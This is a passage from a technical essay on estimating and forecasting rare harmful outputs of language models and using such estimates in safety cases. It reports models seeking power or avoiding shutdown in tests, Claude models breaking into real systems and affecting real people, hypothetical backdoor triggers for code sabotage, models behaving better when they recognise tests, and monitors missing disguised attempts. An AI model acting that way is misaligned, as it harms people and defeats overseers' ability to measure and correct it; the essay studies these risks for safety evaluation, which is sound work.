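Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing products, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. For those audits, they also suggest giving extra weight to the rarest events.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* uses the loss to compare four methods on single-token events. The table shows the average losses for models with one, two and four layers.

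| Method | $\alpha=1.5$: 1, 2 and 4 layers | $\alpha=2$: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 7.9, 2,020, 857 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

QLD replaces GA-AMLS as the best-scoring method when the scoring penalises underestimates more heavily. At $\alpha = 2$, the penalty is about 990 for an estimate 1,000 times too low and about 6 for one 1,000 times too high, so a few severe underestimates can determine a method's average penalty.

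ITGIS and MHIS had the lowest losses in Wu and Hilton's original comparison, but here they have the highest. They often return zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton's fitted curve had replaced those zeros with positive values. The new loss's penalty for a zero depends on $\varepsilon$, but the choice of $\varepsilon$ barely affects the order of GA-AMLS and QLD.

The reference values add some uncertainty. Even with 4.3 billion prompts, a token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at $\alpha = 1.5$. It still outperformed QLD when they gave extra weight to the rarest of the remaining tokens.

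### What to report with a tail estimate

A report of a tail probability should state:

- the exact model version, any filters around it, and the prompt or population of prompts;
- the temperature, any top-p or top-k cut-off, and the limit on response length;
- the definition of the event, the judge and its threshold, and how many hits a person re-checked;
- how the tester built the proposal, and how many rollouts went into tuning it as well as into the final estimate;
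- the number of hits, their effective sample size and the largest weight's share, or the convergence checks if the method used chains;
- the estimate and its interval, and whether the interval covers anything besides random error;
- the results from every other proposal, including any that the tester rejected;
- the lowest probability at which anyone has compared the method with a known value, and how large the errors were there;
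- the upper bound from plain samples of the target, even if it is thousands of times higher than the estimate.

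## From single prompts to a whole deployment

An estimate of query risk applies to one exact prompt. Users word the same request in many ways and make requests that no tester thought of, so a developer also needs to know how much the risk varies between prompts and how high it gets among untested prompts.

### One request in 25 wordings

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. They asked for ordinary rewording, not attempts to defeat the safety training. They estimated the query risk of every version by importance sampling and found that rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude. The table gives their estimates for a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

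| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |

The ratio for Phi-4 is about 300 million, but it depends on an estimate far too low to check. Plain sampling supports the general pattern. With 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11 of 100 original requests, and to 61 when Angell and colleagues replaced each request with its riskiest rewrite.

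These comparisons show how widely the risk varies with wording, but they are not evidence that rewording tends to raise it. Even if wording affected the risk purely at random, the riskiest of 25 rewrites would be riskier than the original 25 times out of 26. Some rewrites are also milder than the original. For example, a request about beating up a neighbour became one about physically confronting him.

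Even so, the risk for the original wording can differ greatly from the average across wordings. If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 versions of the request in the table, Phi-4's average risk would be at least 6 in 100,000, more than 10 million times the estimate for the original.

### The worst of n prompts

Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts in some population whose query risk is at most $\tau$. One random prompt stays at or below $\tau$ with probability $F(\tau)$, and $n$ independent prompts all do so with probability $F(\tau)^n$. The chance that the worst of them exceeds $\tau$ is therefore

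$$P\Big(\max_{i\le n} r(z_i) > \tau\Big) = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

where $r(z_i)$ is the query risk of prompt $z_i$. If 1 prompt in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, the chance of receiving at least one such prompt is 9.5% among 100 prompts and 63% among 1,000.

This is the chance that a dangerous prompt arrives, which is different from the chance that the model misbehaves. The chance that the behaviour occurs at least once in $n$ uses is $1-(1-\bar r)^n$, where $\bar r$ is the average query risk. In the example, the dangerous prompts contribute at least 1 in 10,000 to that average, so the behaviour has at least a 9.5% chance of occurring in 1,000 uses.

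Angell and colleagues tested the worst-of-$n$ formula on all 7,725 rewrites. They estimated $F$ from a random 30% and used it to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were close to the actual results at several thresholds.

The random split makes this test easier than a real forecast. On average, 7.5 of each request's 25 rewrites fall in the evaluation set, and the chance that any of the 309 requests has none there is only about 4%. The test therefore measures how well the method forecasts new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. Suppose three requests produced all the dangerous wordings. A random split would put close to 30% of those wordings in the evaluation set, which is ideal for estimating $F$. A split that kept each request's rewrites together would leave all three requests out of the evaluation set 34% of the time, and the forecast would then be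 zero. The random split's advantage may be smaller in practice because risk varies so much between wordings of one request, but only a split by request would measure it.

The formula also can't forecast a risk higher than any in the evaluation set. If none of about 2,300 evaluation prompts exceeds $\tau$, the estimate of $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the forecast is zero for any $n$. Yet by the rule of three, up to 0.13% of prompts could exceed $\tau$, and at that rate 1,000 new prompts would have a 73% chance of including at least one.

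### Extending a line through the highest risks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to risks that the evaluation set doesn't contain. They call query risk the *elicitation probability*, $p$, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, they assume that for high scores

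$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is then $-(\log n + b)/a$, which they convert back into a probability.

The assumption comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws approaches one of three families. In the tail of one of these, the Gumbel, $\log S$ is a straight line. Jones and colleagues justify this choice partly by analogy with the regular way a model's loss falls as training increases, so it has to be tested on data.

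Along the line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose 1 evaluation prompt in 100 has a risk of at least $10^{-6}$, and 1 in 1,000 has a risk of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from $-6$ to $-4$, so the forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts is $10^{-2.67}$, or about 1 in 460. For 100,000 prompts it is $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1 in 60.

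### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they had a model without refusal training write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 hazardous chemical and biological topics. For misaligned actions, they generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and used multiple-choice questions to test whether the model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. In most forecasts, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict results for 10,000 to 90,000, up to almost three orders of magnitude more.

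The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast | Line | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one occurrence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
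| Misaligned actions: highest query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above 50% risk | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest misuse risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The error of 0.06 looks far better partly because many of those risks were already high and had little room to rise. The error was 0.19 on questions where no evaluation prompt had exceeded 50%.

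In most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the hazardous information, rather than estimating the chance of any harmful answer. This takes a single pass through the model, but the probability of one wording can be far below the true query risk, and the prompts most likely to produce that sentence may not be the most dangerous ones.

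They checked the shortcut by sampling 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and searching for a relevant keyword. The highest risks often followed a straight line here too. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but only three in four forecasts were right about whether the highest risk would pass 50%. Like Angell and colleagues, they suggest using importance sampling to make such estimates with less compute.

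### When the evaluation set lacks a kind of prompt

Risk has been harder to forecast on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the line to toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They defined the risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

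The forecast's error has several parts. Chance variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low, and a rare kind of prompt missing from the evaluation set makes it too low. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. If the ordinary prompts carry little information about the attacks, no way of fitting the line can correct the forecast.

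Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. This training cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment and also lowered the highest risk. But they tested it only on the kinds of prompts included in training and on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can take test prompts from real conversations instead of inventing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that users had with OpenAI's previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. A judge checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules or lies about what a tool returned. The share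 of responses it flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, the developer can check the forecast by running the same judge on the new model's real conversations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers fixed the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

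The correlation is high largely because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that every rate stayed the same as for the previous model. In the planned statistical test, the simulation did no better overall than this assumption. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours.

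Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than assuming no change for eight. This comparison favours the simulation because it leaves out the cases where assuming no change works best. Nobody knows beforehand which rates will change. More usefully, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of these larger changes across the three models.

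The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator and present the result as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. They concluded that most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

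Replayed conversations also look real to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all conversations from traditional evaluations. This matters if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Outside testers without access to private conversations can replay WildChat instead, with an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent OpenAI data.

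### Reaching rarer behaviour

Deployment simulation is plain sampling over both prompts and responses, so it can miss behaviours too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts its limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment. They found none, so they could rule out, with 95% confidence, any that occurred in more than 0.00286% of responses, or about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average and almost certainly at least ten. The calculation assumes that the search would detect anything that appears ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds. A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur 28 times in a million responses.

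Williams and colleagues suggest reaching rarer behaviours by replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for it. A tester could sort conversations into groups and estimate the overall rate as

$$\hat p = \sum_k \pi_k\,\frac{1}{m_k}\sum_{i=1}^{m_k}\hat r(z_{k,i})$$

where $\pi_k$ is group $k$'s share of real use, $m_k$ is the number of conversations replayed from it, and $\hat r(z_{k,i})$ is the estimated query risk of each one. The tester needs to know only each group's share, not the probability of each individual prompt. Importance sampling can supply the query risks, so the method makes both dangerous prompts and rare responses more common.

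Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky. The behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 responses in the marked conversations and 1 in 10 million in the rest, or about 1.1 in a million overall. A million random replays would contain about one case. Using half the replays on the risky group would produce about 50 cases and a much more precise estimate. But the other half would probably contain none, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 6 in a million for the unmarked conversations, which would account for most of the upper bound on the overall rate.

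A tester could then forecast the risk of the worst unseen prompt by fitting Jones and colleagues' line to the estimated query risks. The tester should first re-estimate the highest risks with fresh samples, because the ten highest estimates will tend to include some that are too high by chance.

### When the prompts change

All these forecasts depend on future prompts resembling past ones, at least among the riskiest prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of prompts can be almost identical by KL divergence and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. If a new kind of prompt makes up one message in a million, comparing ordinary samples will probably miss it, but ten million messages will contain about ten examples.

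The average risk is less sensitive to gradual change, because it can't rise by more than a factor of $c$ if no prompt becomes more than $c$ times as common. Gradual change can still matter. Williams and colleagues found that a typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

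Adversaries can make $c$ very large. Suppose a prompt elicits the behaviour half the time but makes up only one message in 100 million, so it contributes 5 in a billion to the average risk. If someone publishes the prompt and it becomes one message in 10,000, its contribution rises to 5 in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu warn that such shifts can make catastrophic failures much more common.

Attackers can also search for prompts in the tail by trying different wordings and keeping the one that works best, as the rewriting experiment did with only 25 attempts. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. In the password experiment, drawing the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks made the squared error 4.5 times larger. A secret trigger, chosen by an attacker or by the model itself, might never appear in past conversations.

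Replaying a long conversation keeps the earlier model's replies, so it can't show how the new model's replies would have changed what the user wrote next. Simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts in Williams and colleagues' preliminary experiments, but those forecasts were for behaviours common enough to measure by plain sampling.

An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, so a small risk per action adds up to a much larger risk per task. A constant risk of 1 in 100,000 per action becomes about 1 in 500 over 200 actions. The results of those actions also depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast.

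Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour from simulated Codex use.

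A simulation that looks realistic on typical tasks may still produce unusual tool failures too rarely. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so this could make the forecast too low for the rarest behaviours.

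## Using a tail estimate in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a model will have a billion interactions a year, and its developer wants to claim that it will cause fewer than one severe event a year on average. The average rate must then be below 1 in a billion interactions.

### From the claim to the number

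By the rule of three, plain sampling would need 3 billion rollouts without a single occurrence of the behaviour to support that rate with 95% confidence. That is three years of the deployment's traffic. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, 3 billion answers of 300 tokens would cost about $36 million, not counting the cost of the judge. If the judge misses half of the real events, the required number of rollouts doubles.

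The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because at a rate of exactly 1 in a billion there is a 63% chance of at least one severe event during the year. For a 95% chance of a year without one, the rate must be below about 1 in 20 billion. Showing that would take about 58 billion rollouts with no severe events.

Suppose a tester instead uses importance sampling and gets an estimate of 1 in 10 billion from 100,000 rollouts. To infer the claim from that estimate, the developer has to assert five things.

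| Link | What the developer asserts | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Every severe outcome counts as a hit | The written definition of the event |
| Judge | The judge recognises nearly all the hits | Its sensitivity on known examples |
| Prompts | The test prompts represent real use | Records of past use |
| Coverage | The proposal produces every common form of the behaviour | Agreement between different proposals |
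| Extrapolation | The method stays accurate at 1 in 10 billion | Checks at higher rates, and planted behaviours |

Plain sampling needs the first three links too. Coverage and extrapolation are what the shortcut puts in place of the 3 billion rollouts.

It is hard to show that the prompts used for the estimate represent those the model will receive in deployment. Williams and colleagues had to exclude business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files from their deployment simulations, so their forecasts apply best to the remaining traffic.

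The choice of population can also affect a rate far more than the choice of estimator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests where internet access seemed possible found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts, including many from unrelated tests and training, found the same four and nothing else as severe, or 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because many of the added transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into real systems.

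A small doubt about any link can outweigh the estimate itself. Let $\delta$ be the probability that some assumption fails, $p_{\text{est}}$ the estimated rate and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ the true rate if an assumption fails. The expected rate is then

$$(1-\delta)\,p_{\text{est}} + \delta\,p_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose the tester also has 3 million clean plain samples, so a missed form of the behaviour could still be as common as 1 in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the proposal missed a form that common, the second term alone is 1 in 100 million, ten times the claimed limit. A lower estimate wouldn't reduce this term, so the developer would have to be at least 99.9% sure that nothing so common was missed.

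### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. They argue, however, that nobody could show that complex software met it.

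They start with the best possible test result, which is no failures at all. If someone with no prior knowledge of the software sees it run for time $t_0$ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a thousand clean hours, the chance that the next thousand will also be clean is therefore only 50%. If we count interactions instead of hours, 3 billion clean rollouts give a 75% chance of a clean year, and a 95% chance would require 19 billion. That is about a third of the 58 billion calculated above, which is consistent with their remark that Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within a factor of ten.

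Finding and fixing failures doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini report that in one command and control system, a twelvefold increase in total testing time raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Testing finds the common faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the software needs a long run without failures after every fix. Retraining a language model is a drastic fix because it can change the response to any prompt.

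### Which replies carry over

Testers can also draw on how earlier products turned out. If all $n$ earlier products of a method met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one does is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the next product still has about an 8% chance of falling short. Even that assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. For language models, nobody has even shown that ten earlier models met a limit of 1 in a billion.

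Reliability engineers later developed *conservative Bayesian bounds*, which use only the part of a prior belief that someone can defend and assume the worst about the rest. Suppose a developer is confident to degree $\theta$, before testing, that a behaviour is effectively absent. The worst case puts the remaining probability just above the claimed limit $\tau$, where clean tests are least likely to expose it. After $n$ clean samples, the probability that the claim is false is at most

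$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,e^{-n\tau}}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,e^{-n\tau}}$$

If $\theta$ is 90% and the limit is 1 in a billion, 750 million clean samples, a quarter of what the rule of three requires, raise the developer's confidence to 95%. A million clean samples raise it only to 90.01%, so at any affordable scale nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. A tail estimate would enter this calculation through $\theta$, so the confidence it can add is limited by the developer's confidence in coverage and extrapolation.

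The most practical response is to rely less on the software. Under UK nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, engineers may not assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the required reliability.

For a language model, one such mechanism might be a filter on its outputs. If the model fails once in 100,000 interactions and the filter misses one failure in 10,000, the two together would let through 1 in a billion if they failed independently, but they probably don't. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe clear evidence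 that using several versions helps, but no agreement about how much. If 1% of the model's failures are of a kind the filter never catches, the combined rate is 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the claimed limit.

A safeguard also has to be switched on to work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that lasted eleven months. In the example above, a filter that is off for one interaction in 1,000 lets the behaviour through in at least 1 in 100 million interactions, however well it works the rest of the time.

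Civil aviation's software standard, by contrast, set no numerical limit on errors, because its drafters didn't trust any available method of estimating them. It gave guidance on good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that this approach still requires a very low failure rate but accepts evidence that can't show the software achieves it.

### Behaviour that the tests never trigger

Every link in the table can hold for the tested prompts and the claim can still be badly wrong. Suppose a model sabotages code only when the prompt contains one particular eight-digit number. If every test prompt contains a random eight-digit number, the sabotage rate in testing is 1 in 100 million. If someone who knows the number puts it into one in 10,000 real requests, the sabotage rate in use is 10,000 times higher.

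A better estimator wouldn't detect this. Importance weights correct for sampling from the proposal instead of the test distribution, so even a perfect estimate would be 1 in 100 million, which is accurate for the test distribution but isn't the probability the safety case needs. A search for the trigger would do little better than guessing, because a prompt with seven correct digits produces the same harmless response as one with none.

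A model that recognises tests creates a similar gap without any secret code. If it recognises a share $r$ of tests and behaves perfectly in those, then

$$p_{\text{test}} = (1-r)\,p_{\text{use}}$$

assuming that it never mistakes real use for a test. With $r$ at 99%, 3 billion clean rollouts are worth only 30 million. With $r$ at 100% they are worth nothing. Testers can't simply measure $r$ and correct for it, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic makes this point about its own audits, where choosing transcripts in which the model never mentions being tested is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

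Replaying real conversations makes tests harder to recognise, but it does nothing for a trigger that past users never typed.

Evidence from real incidents is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. A test built from ordinary chats would hardly ever reproduce this behaviour, even though it was common in that setting.

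Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or to awareness of being tested. If awareness is the cause, the lower rate is weak evidence of how the models behave in real use.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model behave more safely, though. In the four break-ins described earlier, the test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believes its targets are fake may attack them more readily, so a test can overstate the behaviour's rate in real use as well as understate it.

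### Estimating from the inside

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work on rare outputs, has a reply to the trigger problem. ARC proposes testing on a distribution of inputs "wide enough" to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could meet in use. The tester then estimates how often the model would do something catastrophic on that distribution. If no input is more than $K$ times as common in use as it is in the wide distribution, then

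$$p_{\text{use}} \le K\,p_{\text{wide}}$$

In the eight-digit example, $K$ is at least 10,000, because the secret number appears in 1 in 10,000 real requests but only 1 in 100 million test prompts. If $K$ is 10,000, showing that the rate in use is below 1 in a billion would require showing that the rate on the wide distribution is below 1 in 10 trillion. $K$ would be far larger if the trigger could be any ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, because a uniform distribution would give each possibility a probability of $10^{-50}$.

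No sampler could estimate such rates without finding the trigger. ARC therefore prefers activation extrapolation, which doesn't need an example of the event. It also suggests training the model to lower the estimate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which needs inputs that cause the failure. Training against an estimate from activations might reduce failures that no search has found.

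This reply works only in principle. Wu and Hilton's tests, and Parulekar and Liu's in 2026, covered only single-token events in models with at most four layers, and some estimates were still more than 1,000 times too low. When $K$ is large, a modest relative error in $p_{\text{wide}}$ produces a large absolute error in the bound. The proposal also assumes a detector that can tell whether an action would cause large-scale harm, so it does not strengthen the event and judge links.

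### What developers' risk reports rely on

Published arguments about catastrophic misalignment mostly depend on what models can do. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's models of summer 2025 to be very low, though "not fully negligible". Their main claims were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on highly complex tasks, was weak at deception on complex tasks, and had no consistent dangerous goals.

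Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more formal argument with eight main claims. None of the eight is a tail probability. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the argument, explains that Anthropic writes the risk from each kind of misalignment as a product:

$$P(\text{it occurs}) \times \text{expected harm if it occurs} \times \text{share of harm not prevented}$$

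Anthropic rates the terms in this formula in words such as "low" and "very low". Using a tail estimate to put a number on the first factor would require an event that a judge can recognise. An abusive reply is fairly easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell whether one rollout is part of an effort to corrupt a future model's training.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without being noticed. The absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there is little of it if this claim is right, but much weaker evidence if it is wrong. Anthropic treats triggered behaviour separately, as "context-dependent misalignment", and is less confident about it than about misalignment that shows up across many inputs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that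 the context could simply be that the model is confident it isn't being trained or tested.

Part of the argument rests on Anthropic's expectation that a misaligned model would make many harmful attempts before it succeeded, so monitoring would catch at least one. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. That chance falls to 10% if a single attempt is enough to do the damage, and to zero if all 30 use a disguise that the monitor can't recognise. A tail estimate could help to show how many attempts to expect, but it couldn't show that they would differ from one another.

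METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, reviewed this part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively light and based only on the internal version of the report.

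That judgement will get less reassuring as capabilities grow. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), reviewers with much more access again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But they thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research.

OpenAI's deployment simulations come closer to a statistical safety argument, but their limit for new kinds of misalignment, about 1 in 35,000 responses, is nearly 29,000 times higher than 1 in a billion. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional stress tests crucial for tail risks, and say the size of the largest forecast errors limits how far anyone can rely on the forecasts.

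### What each use requires

A tail estimate that is too weak to support a safety claim can still be strong enough for other decisions.

| Use | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Refuting a safety claim | The hits are real, the weights are correct, and the prompts are at least as common in use as assumed |
| Detecting a regression | Errors are similar before and after the change |
| Ranking models | Errors are similar across different models |
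| Supporting a safety claim | All five links, with no important trigger missing from the tests |

Refuting a safety claim is the easiest use of a tail estimate, because most gaps in the estimate, such as a missed form of the behaviour, mean that the true rate is higher. Dividing a weighted estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower limit, so an estimate of 1 in 10 million implies a rate of at least 5 in a billion and refutes a claim that the rate is below 1 in a billion. A single dangerous prompt can be enough to refute that claim. If the prompt makes up one message in a million and the model misbehaves on it 1% of the time, that prompt alone adds 1 in 100 million to the overall rate.

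To detect a regression, a tester compares two versions of the same model using the same prompts and judge. If the method underestimates both rates by a factor of 50, their ratio is still correct. A rise in the estimate from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million is then a good reason to investigate, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary investigation. An unchanged estimate is less informative, because the new training may have created a form of the behaviour that the old proposal never produces.

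Ranking different developers' models is riskier, since a proposal may suit one model much better than another. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a gap of less than a hundredfold doesn't settle which model is safer. A harmless control, like Skapars and Manino's goblins, can help show whether a model that seems safe is just hard to steer.

A developer that wants to support a claim of 1 in a billion would probably do better to divide it between the model and its safeguards, as the nuclear guidelines do. About 30,000 ordinary samples with no failures support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the model, if the event, judge and prompts are right. The safeguards then have to stop all but 1 in 100,000 of the model's failures. To show that they do, the developer would need them to catch every one of about 300,000 failures, which is more than ordinary testing will ever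 produce. Steering, splitting and the other search methods can produce that many. But catching 300,000 versions of the same few failures is a much easier test, so the developer would also need to show that the collection is as varied as the failures in real use.
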